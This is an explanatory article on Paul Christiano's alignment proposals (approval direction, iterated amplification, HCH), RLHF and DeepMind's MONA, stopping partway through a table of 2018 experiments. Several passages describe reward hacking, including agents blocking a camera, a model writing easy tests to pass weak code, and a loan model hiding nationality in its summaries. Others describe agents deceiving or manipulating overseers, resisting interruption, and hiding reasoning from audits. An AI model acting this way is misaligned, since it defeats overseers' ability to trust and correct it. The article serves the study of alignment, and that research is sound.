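# Paul Christiano's successive alignment proposals, 2014 to 2026, and what became of each

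## Who is Paul Christiano, and what did he propose when?

Paul Christiano is an American researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators intend. He finished a doctorate in learning theory at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017, worked at OpenAI until 2021, and then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley. From 2014 onwards he proposed four successive research programmes: approval direction, iterated amplification, eliciting latent knowledge, and heuristic arguments.

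Christiano is publicly known mostly for work other than the four programmes. Patel (2026) mentioned none of them when introducing him in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from November of that year. Patel described him as the head of ARC, a former US government official and one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

### Alignment, rewards and ratings

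Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, once asked Christiano what he meant by alignment. Christiano answered that an aligned system is "trying to do what you want it to do", which he called, more precisely, intent alignment. Because this definition concerns what a system is trying to do, a system that misunderstands an instruction or botches a task can still be aligned. Locking a system in a secure computer so that it cannot do harm does not make it aligned, because its aims have not changed. Christiano also treats what people ought to want as a separate problem.

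Christiano explained the danger to Filan by comparing misaligned systems to bad employees. One bad employee is a nuisance, but he imagined an economy with ten such systems for every human, doing nearly all the work that requires thought. If people noticed the problem late, they would have nobody else to do the work, and the systems might already control the means of taking it back.

Most of the methods here involve reinforcement learning. The model, often called the agent, is given a situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. Over many rounds, this raises the average reward. In chess the reward is easy to define, with one point for a win and none for a loss. Nobody has such a formula for whether an answer is helpful or a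 summary is fair.

RLHF puts people's judgement where the formula would go. Raters look at two outputs and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r, such that the scores predict the raters' picks. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict that raters will pick A half the time, and a one-point lead predicts that they will pick A about 73% of the time. The main model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. Producing these scores takes very little compute, so training can run far longer than human raters could keep up with.

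Christiano claims only that reinforcement learning finds a model that collects a lot of reward in the situations it trained on. The model may be trying to get reward, or it may have picked up some other aim that happens to bring reward in those situations, and you can't tell which from a high score.

### When the model knows more than its judge

Rewards can go wrong even when the judge fully understands the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote, uses a cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess, it can earn the reward by switching off its camera. The paper lists five practical problems and traces two of them, harmful side effects and this kind of "reward hacking", to a wrong objective. A third arises when the right objective exists but is impractical to evaluate often, as when an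 expert would need a day to check each piece of work.

A judge who lacks the model's knowledge is worse off than one who lacks time. Christiano has given the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that no human can follow. The overseer (the person, with or without AI helpers, who judges the system's actions during training) can approve the design and see what happens, but this rewards designs that turn out well as far as anyone can tell, which may differ from designs that are good. The overseer can instead reject whatever people do not understand, but this gives up a large part of what the system could do. More raters of the same ability would not help. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, similarly argues that RLHF, which trains models on raters' thumbs up or thumbs down, works well for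 models like ChatGPT, but that people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. Researchers call the search for better methods scalable oversight.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that developers now train agents "to get as much reward as they can", and that this could lead agents to undermine human control and cover their tracks. He cited recent incidents as evidence that the worry was no longer only theoretical. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and described both figures as subjective.

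### The timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Approval direction: have an agent choose the action its overseer would rate highest, instead of pursuing a goal in the world. |
| 2015 to 2019 | Iterated amplification: let a person consult many copies of an AI assistant, train one fast model to reproduce what they do together, and repeat, so that model and overseer improve together. |
| November 2016 | Christiano publishes his essay on "prosaic" alignment. |
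| 2017 to 2021 | He works at OpenAI. |
| April 2021 | He founds ARC. |
| December 2021 | Eliciting latent knowledge: get a model to report what it internally represents as true, even where people could not check. |
| 2022 | Heuristic arguments: predict what a model will do by reasoning about its structure, with estimates that assume quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. |
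| April 2024 | He joins the US AI Safety Institute. |
| August 2026 | He is back at ARC, as executive director. |
| September 2026 | He joins the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. |

Accounts of his jobs differ a little. The OpenAI Foundation says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, while Filan introduced him as someone who eventually ran the company's language model alignment team. His government title was Head of AI Safety, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), which dates the announcement to 16 April 2024. In his spoken introduction, Patel called him head of the institute.

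The programmes also overlap more than a table can show. Christiano (2018) gathered 23 posts, all but two under his name, into *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He filed approval direction there among the "basic intuitions" behind amplification, and added that these intuitions might matter more than the scheme. Several of the posts were years old by then. Their dates on the forum suggest that approval direction and amplification appeared together in the autumn of 2018, but approval direction appeared four years earlier.

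### The premise of prosaic alignment

On 19 November 2016, Christiano wrote that it was conceivable that people would build "prosaic" artificial general intelligence (AGI), and his later programmes share this assumption. AGI is a system that can do the range of intellectual work that humans do. It is "prosaic" if its builders use existing learning methods with much more computing power and a lot of engineering, without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

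He thought such a system would most likely learn by reinforcement, and that nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes rather than maximise some easily calculated signal. His example was an automated company that learns to maximise its profit. While the company is weak, its shareholders can keep control of its hardware and reward, and the law can restrain it. As the technology improves, the company learns to influence governments and manipulate people, and eventually outmatches its owners and the police. An agreement to use only weaker systems would be precarious, since anyone who broke it would gain an economic advantage. A proposal for alignment therefore has to work on the systems developers actually want to build, with drawbacks they will accept.

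Christiano argued that researchers could start work on alignment before such systems exist, because the alignment ideas of the time depended only weakly on details they would learn later, such as the exact design of the network. He also argued that not knowing the design was a poor reason to wait, because it could reduce their effectiveness only by a limited factor. Even if every possible design needs its own alignment method, and the most likely design has a probability of one in four, researchers who bet on that design are at most four times less effective than researchers who know the right design in advance.

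Christiano gave prosaic AGI a "reasonable chance" of arriving, meaning more than 10%, but did not forecast that it would. He argued that the case still deserved the largest share of alignment research, partly because alignment work matters more if powerful AI comes soon. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, believed that nobody could align such a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that impossibility is very hard to establish, because the claim covers every method anyone might ever think of. He added that if aligning prosaic AGI were impossible, strong evidence of that would be worth having, because the world would then have to rely on coordination to avoid catastrophe.

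Ten years later he reread the essay and called it a good description of 2026. He was judging his own work, but the passage he singled out is specific enough for others to check. He wrote it before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In it, he suggested that a large neural network might replicate fast human thinking, that simple mechanisms such as memory and attention could extend it to human level, and that a variant of reinforcement learning might train the whole system. That is close to how developers build AI agents now. He expects the changes between present systems and broadly superhuman ones to be, if anything, smaller than the changes of the past decade.

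He was less satisfied with the essay's advice to researchers. He now thinks that in 2016 he put too much weight on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he believes should make up the large majority of alignment work. This concession matters more than he suggests, because in the essay he played down what researchers would learn from having powerful models, and it is hard to study trained models scientifically without having any. He still holds part of the older view, and would not bet that watching current methods fail will show anyone how to fix them. On the evidence so far, the essay was better as a description of the technology than as a guide to dividing up research effort.

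### Continued, absorbed or lapsed

After its author moves on to other work, a proposal counts as continued if other people extend it by name, absorbed if they use its central idea under another name, and lapsed if no one but its author has published work extending it.

Later papers by other people are the main evidence that a proposal was extended. A paper counts as an extension only if it adds something to the proposal, such as an experiment, a proof or a changed procedure. A summary or critique shows only that people were still reading the proposal. Christiano's colleagues at ARC count as other people, but a paper from a group with no ties to him is stronger evidence, because he did not hire its authors to work on his idea.

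The strongest evidence that others absorbed a proposal is explicit credit, either a citation where researchers describe their method or a plain statement from them about where the idea came from. A resemblance between an old blog post and a new training method proves little, because two groups can easily arrive at the same idea on their own.

Use in trained systems is another kind of evidence. If a developer trains a model with some version of a proposal, the developer at least thought the idea worth trying. If the developer doesn't credit the proposal, however, the idea may have come from elsewhere. Companies also do not publish everything they do, so "lapsed" is the least secure of the three verdicts. It rests on a search that found nothing, and a single paper could overturn it. A verdict on a whole programme also may not apply to each of its parts. The 2018 sequence has separate posts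 on "reliability amplification", "security amplification" and "meta-execution", and any of these could lapse while work on amplification continued.

Counting citations would be simpler, but the count can be too high or too low. Researchers stop citing an idea once everyone accepts it, and they don't cite arguments they have forgotten. In *Prosaic AI alignment*, a tenth-anniversary look back at the 2016 essay, Morgan S (2026) judged that the essay's approach had become more or less the standard way of thinking in AI safety "even if people forgot the original arguments". Christiano also published most of his early proposals as blog posts, which citation databases cover poorly.

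Large citation totals can be just as misleading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has six authors and covers five problems, so a researcher who cites it may be interested only in side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase, and not in oversight. Papers on RLHF would dominate any count for Christiano's work, though RLHF is not one of the four programmes. A critic who cites a proposal to reject it also adds as much to the total as someone who spends two years building on it.

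## What was approval direction, and did it survive?

In his December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposed an agent that pursues no goal in the world. The agent estimates how its overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. When Christiano began writing about alignment, many researchers expected advanced AI systems to pursue goals, and they asked how to choose goals that people could live with.

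About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he stated the rule more formally. The agent picks the action a that maximises V(a), where V(a) measures how good the overseer would judge a to be after reflection. A goal-directed agent instead maximises a utility function U that scores possible outcomes, so it values an action only for its results.

The agent works from a prediction of the overseer's rating, so the overseer does not have to rate every action. One person can therefore oversee many agents, and each agent can predict the rating that person would give after several hours of thought, with assistants and powerful computers. Christiano later described a version he thought programmers could write with the methods then available. In it, a person reviews a small random share of the agent's proposed actions and scores each from −1 to 1, and the agent learns to propose actions that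 would score well if someone reviewed them.

### Deleting a file

Suppose an assistant has to free up space on a full disk. It finds a large file that nobody has opened for two years and estimates a 90% chance that a copy exists elsewhere. It can delete the file or ask the owner first.

If the assistant's goal is to maximise free space, it deletes the file. Asking the owner first would free no space, and the owner might say no. The assistant ignores the risk of destroying the only copy, because nobody wrote that risk into the goal. If the owner tries to interrupt, the assistant has a reason to finish first.

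An approval-directed assistant predicts ratings instead. Suppose the owner would rate a harmless deletion 1, a question 0.95, and the loss of the only copy 0. Deleting has an expected rating of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is lower than 0.95, so the assistant asks. If the owner tells it to stop, it stops, because it expects a low rating for carrying on.

The result depends on how the owner rates actions. If they gave 1 to whichever action was best in hindsight and 0 to the other, deleting would have an expected rating of 0.9 and asking 0.1, so the agent would delete the file. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano gave the example of a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing, which an agent will drive across if its overseer rates this way. He advised overseers to judge an action by what the agent knew at the time and to penalise dangerous mistakes far more than excessive caution.

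A better goal that counted the value of lost files would also have led the assistant to ask. But if the designer forgot to include something in the goal, an approval-directed assistant can still take it into account by predicting its owner's reaction. Approval direction does worse if the file contains malicious software that only the assistant can recognise, and no amount of reflection would convince the owner. The approval-directed assistant would then leave the file alone, while an assistant with the goal of keeping the computer safe would delete it.

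### The case for it

Christiano's first argument was that people can judge actions more easily than futures. A person might have to learn more than humanity yet knows, and settle every open question about what to value, to say which future is best. But an overseer needs to know only what an agent knows to rate its actions well enough to guide it. In *Abstract approval-direction* he imagined an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The overseer only has to judge which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the agent's evidence.

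The designer also has less to get right in advance. A goal-directed agent may keep a bad decision theory, or bad starting assumptions about probability, because it sees nothing wrong with them. An approval-directed agent can change how it reasons, or even replace its overseer, whenever its current overseer would approve.

He also expected errors to be milder. If the overseer is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, the agent works half-heartedly, which people soon notice, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the fault. An approval-directed agent that is firmly told to switch off will do so even if it believes it could do more good by running on, because it expects its overseer to disapprove of that. Researchers call this willingness to accept correction corrigibility. Christiano admitted that his design explains little about how a machine should doubt its own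 reasoning, since it leaves that problem to the overseer.

All these advantages assume that developers can build an agent that follows its overseer's approval. In 2014 Christiano doubted that they could do so by testing many possible agents, without looking inside them, and keeping those that behaved well. An agent that maximises approval in tests may not do so elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably maximise it. He later withdrew this conclusion and wrote that such a search could probably produce approval-directed agents. The change fit his new assumption that powerful AI would come from existing learning methods, but an agent could still behave differently outside its tests.

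### What could go wrong

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and its overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good its decisions can be. Christiano accepted this in *Approval directed agents* and looked for ways to make the overseer less of a limit. In chess, for example, the overseer could rate the program's small choices about which lines of play to explore, rather than its final move. If the overseer carefully judged a great many small decisions, the whole system could become much smarter than the overseer.

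A capable agent that searches widely enough for whatever the overseer would rate highest may also find a proposal that distorts the overseer's judgement as soon as they read it. Christiano acknowledged that some researchers considered this fatal. He proposed applying approval to the agent's internal steps as well. The overseer would disapprove of a search for ways to trick them, so the agent would never begin one. This would work only if somebody could see and understand those steps, and a trained neural network's reasoning isn't in a form that a person can rate.

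A third difficulty is that the overseer has to rate an action before anyone knows what it will lead to. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, made this point in 2020 with the example of an agent that sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, but with approval they have to decide right away whether sending the email was wise. Ngo thought that in practice overseers would predict the outcome and rate that, in which case they might as well look at the real outcome.

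Defenders of approval answered that somebody has to predict the distant effects of actions anyway, and that nobody yet has a good reason to trust the agent to do it. They and Ngo broadly agreed that their dispute was over whether an overseer can rate an action without estimating how good its consequences are. The defenders accepted that an overseer less capable than the agent would probably have to rely on consequences, but expected a more capable one to have other ways of judging. Ngo had also mainly been considering more capable overseers, and still doubted that they would have other ways. He thought the answer would depend on how the overseer became more capable.

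Christiano's general reply, in *Abstract approval-direction*, was that goal-directed designs face the same problems. Under either design, anyone who wants a machine to respect a person's considered wishes has to define "the person" and "considered", and has to build something that reliably maximises what it is told to. This reply shows at most that approval direction is no worse than goal direction. He also conceded that his preferred method, learning from real ratings, adds a new difficulty, because the overseer has to actually do the reflecting, over perhaps a week and with the AI systems available at the time, and may still know too little to judge.

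Christiano proposed bootstrapping to get a better overseer. A person who thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than they are. That agent can then help oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on, until the technology, rather than the overseer, is the limit. In practice, a person rating an action would consult a copy of the agent, which they would oversee in the same way. The copy is little help at first, but as it learns, the person and the copy together give better ratings, which train a better agent. He developed this idea into iterated amplification, and it became more important to his work than the rule for choosing actions.

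### Is reinforcement learning from human feedback its heir?

The best-known method for training AI systems on human judgement came three years later. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one, usually within five seconds. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained, and new comparisons kept coming in throughout.

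People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and five hours of the raters' time, and the robot tasks used 700 comparisons. The agents learned most of the tasks. With about an hour of feedback, the team could also teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which they saw no clear way to write a reward by hand. They had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because otherwise the agent could exploit weaknesses in the reward model. This was a small, early case of an agent finding actions that score well but aren't good, though it exploited errors in a network's judgment rather than a person's.

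Like approval direction, the method replaces a written goal with a prediction of what people will think. But the 2017 agents maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so they could accept a low reward now to get higher ones later. In effect, they pursued a goal learned from people. The raters were asked to compare what they saw in the clips, not to estimate how useful each action would prove later. Chatbot training is closer to Christiano's 2014 rule, because it typically treats a complete response as a single action with its own rating.

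Little documentation links approval direction to RLHF. In the related work section of their RLHF paper, Christiano and colleagues traced their method to earlier research on learning from preferences and did not mention approval direction. But Christiano later explained that from 2015 he thought the simplest plausible way to align a system was to have people evaluate its actions and train it to produce the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to fail eventually, and worked on human feedback partly to get other researchers interested in fixing them. RLHF therefore continued his broader aim, but its original version left out the rule that an agent should choose each action only for that action's own rating.

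### MONA brings back the single step

Google DeepMind researchers returned to that rule in January 2025. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the undeserved reward alone. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action that maximises

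r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains it to maximise

r₁ + A,

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. All the foresight that training rewards is in A, and the overseer has to supply it without seeing what the action led to.

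Farquhar and colleagues proved, in a simplified causal model, that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval for its present action, for instance by misleading a human rater. The old objection about fooling the overseer therefore still applies, but an agent has less opportunity to do so in a single step.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback in the main experiments. In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to be graded by those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on hidden ones. The setting was partly artificial because the researchers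 had told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave it room to improve.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. Its performance collapsed when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as cash flow allowed, and the swap didn't affect it.

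The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent with ordinary training blocked the camera with a box and scored more than once, while the MONA agent did not.

These results depend on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the rater's opinion with the result that a fixed copy of the model got by finishing the task, and the hidden signalling came back. Ngo's suggestion that overseers might as well look at the real outcome could therefore bring back the hacking that MONA is meant to prevent. MONA cannot stop hacks that fit inside one step, and it would probably never have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in the board game Go that experts at first took for a blunder. The team advised against using MONA on the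 systems of the time, because developers could still mostly detect and patch those systems' hacks. They meant it for much more capable systems.

### Credit and follow-ups

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They formalised and tested an approval signal, and cited Christiano's 2014 essay as having "a similar conceptual target". When they announced the work, they said that the signal drew on his proposals. One of the team later recalled getting the idea from Christiano or his blog posts and passing it on to most of the others. This is the explicit credit that the test for absorption requires. Approval direction survives under another name, in work by a group that Christiano did not hire.

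In April 2025, Google DeepMind included the method in its wider safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, again citing Christiano alongside MONA. The plan presents approval as a way to recover some of the performance lost through short-sighted training, and warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit it. It also says that, with the notable exception of this method, nobody had tested related ideas in frontier systems. For that test it cites the MONA paper, whose language-model tasks had two steps each.

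Most of that team soon moved on to other projects. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the clearest follow-up. Heath, an independent researcher, rebuilt the grid experiment and asked what happens when the overseer's approval comes from a learned, imperfect model. His main comparison, in which ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time and MONA never did, uses data the original team had released, so it doesn't independently confirm their result.

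In Heath's new runs, the agent with the best learned overseer never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. He trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he attributes the low score to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn the hack, so his results don't yet show whether a learned overseer could teach the task without teaching the hack.

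## How was iterated amplification meant to work?

Approval direction works best when the overseer is more capable than the agent. Christiano planned to get such an overseer by bootstrapping, in which a person judges the agent with help from copies of it.

In *Capability amplification* (2016), Christiano proposed defining a way to turn any AI system into a somewhat better one, without first defining good behaviour. He took this approach because people want powerful AI systems to improve on human ability and judgement, so it isn't enough for the systems to imitate humans or do what looks good to them, and nobody can write down precisely what people do want.

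His example was a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can still use it to find out, by asking how to measure solubility and then how much of each will dissolve in a litre. The system answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

### The loop

Call the person H, and the model after n rounds of training M(n). In the amplification step, H takes a hard question, splits it into easier ones, gives each to a copy of M(n) and combines the answers. This team of person and copies, written Amplify(H, M(n)), is slower and more expensive than a single copy, but it should give better answers. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to produce the team's answers directly. H then uses copies of the new model to answer harder questions, and the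 loop repeats:

M(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, M(n))).

The formula follows the pseudocode in Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), which summarized the scheme and called it IDA. In Cotra's example of a personal assistant, the person might ask one copy of the model to find a time for a weekly meeting, another to choose the client's lunch and a third to balance the client's budget. The person could then use all three results to make better decisions than they could alone.

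The starting model can be an untrained network that answers at random. The person ignores its answers and answers what they can alone, and the next model learns to answer those questions too. In the next round, the person can use copies of that model for the easy parts of slightly harder questions.

The scheme assumes that a person can split a large task into clear parts and do the smallest parts themselves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the first experiments, gives the example of defending a computer network. Nobody can keep track of every detail of a large network's security, but a person can ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These questions can be split further, down to ones such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

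### Two levels of splitting

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. A model trained to imitate people's choices would copy their mistakes, while one trained on how well such systems turn out would have to wait ten years for each new piece of data.

Suppose the choice is between a tram line and a fleet of buses. The person splits it into three questions: which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits again into the price of building each system, the price of maintaining it, and how to weigh costs now against later ones. Estimating the building price could be split further into looking up similar projects and asking how this one differs.

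Suppose the tram costs $900 million to build and $20 million a year to maintain, while the buses cost $300 million and $45 million. Over 30 years the tram is cheaper, at $1.5 billion against $1.65 billion. But if the person discounts future costs by 3% a year, the buses are cheaper, at about $1.18 billion against $1.29 billion. Choosing a discount rate is partly a value judgement. Christiano and his co-authors hoped the model would learn such judgements from the person while learning to do the task.

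The two levels happen in different rounds. In an earlier round, the person answers the question about cost by splitting it, and the model learns to answer it directly. In a later round, the person splits the question about which design is better, and a copy of the model answers the part about cost directly. The splits only produce training data. Christiano and colleagues expected the finished model to work in its own way, which could be much more efficient than solving each part separately, so a person who has approved every split still hasn't seen how the finished model reasons.

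The work doesn't have to be split efficiently either. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from the result. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and the person doesn't have to manage office politics among them.

### HCH

In January 2016, Christiano named the ideal version of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they had the machine. The person is in effect consulting a copy of themselves, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, later one of the scheme's main critics, had suggested the recursive acronym.

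Let H₀ be the person working alone, and let Hₖ₊₁ be the person with access to copies of Hₖ. HCH is the limit of this sequence as k grows. If the person asks three questions at each level, H₁₀ already involves 88,573 copies of the person, so nobody could run the process for many levels. Amplification was meant to train a single fast model that approximates HCH. Christiano argued that, under some simple assumptions, repeated amplification would approach a fixed point very similar to HCH.

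Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems. It gives developers a definite target without a list of the person's values. It is unclear whether HCH would be wise, or even sane, because the definition leaves open how well a huge number of short-lived copies would work together.

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes weak HCH from strong HCH. In the weak version, the copies can only pass questions down and answers up. In the strong version, they can also talk to one another directly and share a memory, which lets them build up knowledge that none of them has alone. By then Christiano meant the strong version when he wrote "HCH", while most of his readers still meant the weak one.

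### Why the final model might be aligned

The safety argument was an induction. If the first model is aligned, and each round turns an aligned model into another aligned model, then every later model is aligned too. For the result to be useful as well as safe, the rounds also have to reach the abilities people need. The argument has four premises:

1. The first model is aligned.
2. Amplification preserves alignment: a person working with copies of an aligned model forms an aligned team.
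3. Distillation preserves alignment: a model trained on an aligned team's answers is aligned.
4. Repeated splitting can reach every ability that people need.

Cotra listed the last three as apparently necessary, but probably not sufficient.

**The first model.** An untrained network is harmless because it can't do anything useful, but it has to acquire the aim of helping from the person. Cotra instead assumed a first model that had learned by imitation to do an assistant's work almost as well as a human. Readers objected that this was misleading, and one reported that Christiano had said he would probably correct it. In Zhu's version, training starts with a question-answering system that has little time to reflect, which makes it too limited to do anything dangerous without the overseer noticing. A developer who started with a more capable model would lose this protection, and the premise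 that the first model is safe would fail if that model already had harmful aims it could hide.

In amplification, a team of model copies can do harm that no copy intends. In Zhu's example, a person wants to increase YouTube's revenue. Some copies suggest increasing the number of views, and others, which haven't been told what the number is for, increase it by counting every view three times. A strange but compelling argument might also make some copies behave unpredictably. And if each copy delegates to another, the copy 100 layers down may have a badly distorted idea of what the person wanted.

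Christiano answered that the models should pass on corrigibility, meaning great caution about whether they are really helping, rather than a complete account of the person's values. A corrigible assistant that was unsure what its overseer wanted would ask. He thought that corrigibility was simple enough to teach and that a somewhat corrigible system would act to make itself more so. If so, small errors would shrink over the rounds instead of growing. Zhu reported that Christiano would be much more pessimistic about the programme if this was wrong. Neither had a proof or an experiment to support it.

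Distillation trains the new model on only a sample of the team's answers. The model can match all of them and still behave differently on other questions, or lose small details that matter later. Even a low error rate is a problem over many rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be only about 37%.

Christiano planned to combine imitation with rewards for actions that the team approved of and random audits by the team, though Zhu said that many readers thought he relied on imitation alone. In an audit, the team would question the new model in detail about its reasoning and severely penalise any sign of deception. This could work because the new model would be more capable than the old one but less capable than the person with many copies of the old one.

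An audit is useful only if the model's explanations match its reasoning. Zhu conceded that nothing guaranteed this, and argued only that honest answers were probably the easiest way for a model to earn its reward. Getting understandable descriptions of a model's reasoning was still an open problem, and the one Christiano was working on most. Training with rewards also brings back the danger that a model will find answers that merely look good to its judge. One reader of Cotra's summary thought the scheme was safe if each model only imitated the team, but unsafe if each model tried to maximise a reward from the team.

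**Reaching every ability.** In 2016, Christiano described a hard case for his own proposal. Copies of a person who has never encountered calculus must write a very good textbook on general relativity, and each copy works for only one day. A day might be too short for any copy to understand the theory, in which case the copies would have to write correct sentences about it together without any of them understanding it.

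He called a barrier of this kind an obstruction. It divides systems into a weaker and a stronger group, and amplification can never lift a system from the weaker group to the level of the stronger one. In an artificial example, a person's brain holds an arbitrary yes-or-no answer for every string of bits, and the only way to get an answer is to read the whole string to that person at one bit per second. If a session lasts N seconds, no amount of teamwork will reveal the answer for a string of N + 1 bits. This is harmless if the answers are random noise, but if they contain knowledge that helps a system make accurate predictions, a system that has it may outcompete one that does not.

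The hope was that human reasoning has no important obstructions, meaning that anyone above some threshold of general ability can eventually solve any problem, given enough time, memory and assistants of similar ability. Zhu reported that Christiano thought most humans past a certain level of intelligence could do this, but chimpanzees could not.

To make the idea more plausible, Zhu imagined a person with an IQ of 180 who starts out knowing only arithmetic and takes 2,000 years to prove Fermat's last theorem. If each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The argument depends on the disputed assumption that a less able person is only slower and never gets permanently stuck.

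Some skills are also hard to split because people can't explain how they do them. Translation is one of Zhu's examples. Christiano apparently accepted that a system would eventually have to rely on statistical patterns it could not break down further. Ought, a nonprofit, was collecting evidence at the time on how well people could split real tasks.

The consequences depend on which premise fails. If splitting tasks can't reproduce some ability, the system will be weaker, and developers may turn to a less safe method that works better. If amplification or distillation fails to preserve alignment, the system may be capable but have the wrong aims, and later rounds would use copies of it to judge its successors.

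### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano grew more optimistic about amplification as a research topic. In October 2016 he thought it was less tractable than his other research problems and unlikely to suit machine learning researchers. A year later, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he called the search for a form of amplification that preserves alignment "a tractable problem today". He posted the essay the day after Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program it had trained without any human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017).

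AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that takes a board position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program runs a 1,600-step search of how the game might continue, guided by the network's estimates. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 50% and another 20%, but the search finds that the first leads to a weak position and selects the second. Training then raises the network's probability for the second move, and the improved network makes later searches better.

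The search is a form of amplification, because it uses the network many times to choose a better move than the network could choose in a single use. Training the network to predict the search's choice is distillation. In Christiano's scheme, a person who splits questions into smaller ones takes the place of the search.

But every game of Go has a winner, so even a simulated game full of bad moves gives the program some evidence of who was ahead. This keeps the network's estimates tied to the rules. Iterated amplification has no such outside score. What counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the results, so if the person makes the same mistake every time, the model will learn it. The discussion below Christiano's essay acknowledges that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and that this concern partly motivated the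 2018 experiments.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero also provides little evidence about alignment. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, pointed out that people usually judge a Go program on a single scale, without separating its alignment from its ability. Christiano wrote that using AlphaGo Zero's kind of search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but he hoped that letting a well-meaning system "think longer" would. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a loop of this kind can produce great ability, but the safety argument needs separate evidence.

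### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn without an outside score. They chose five problems that computers can already solve, withheld the solutions, and gave the system only a way to split each problem into parts. A short hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Requests to the program |
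|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times? | Ask about half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | Ask for the values of the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
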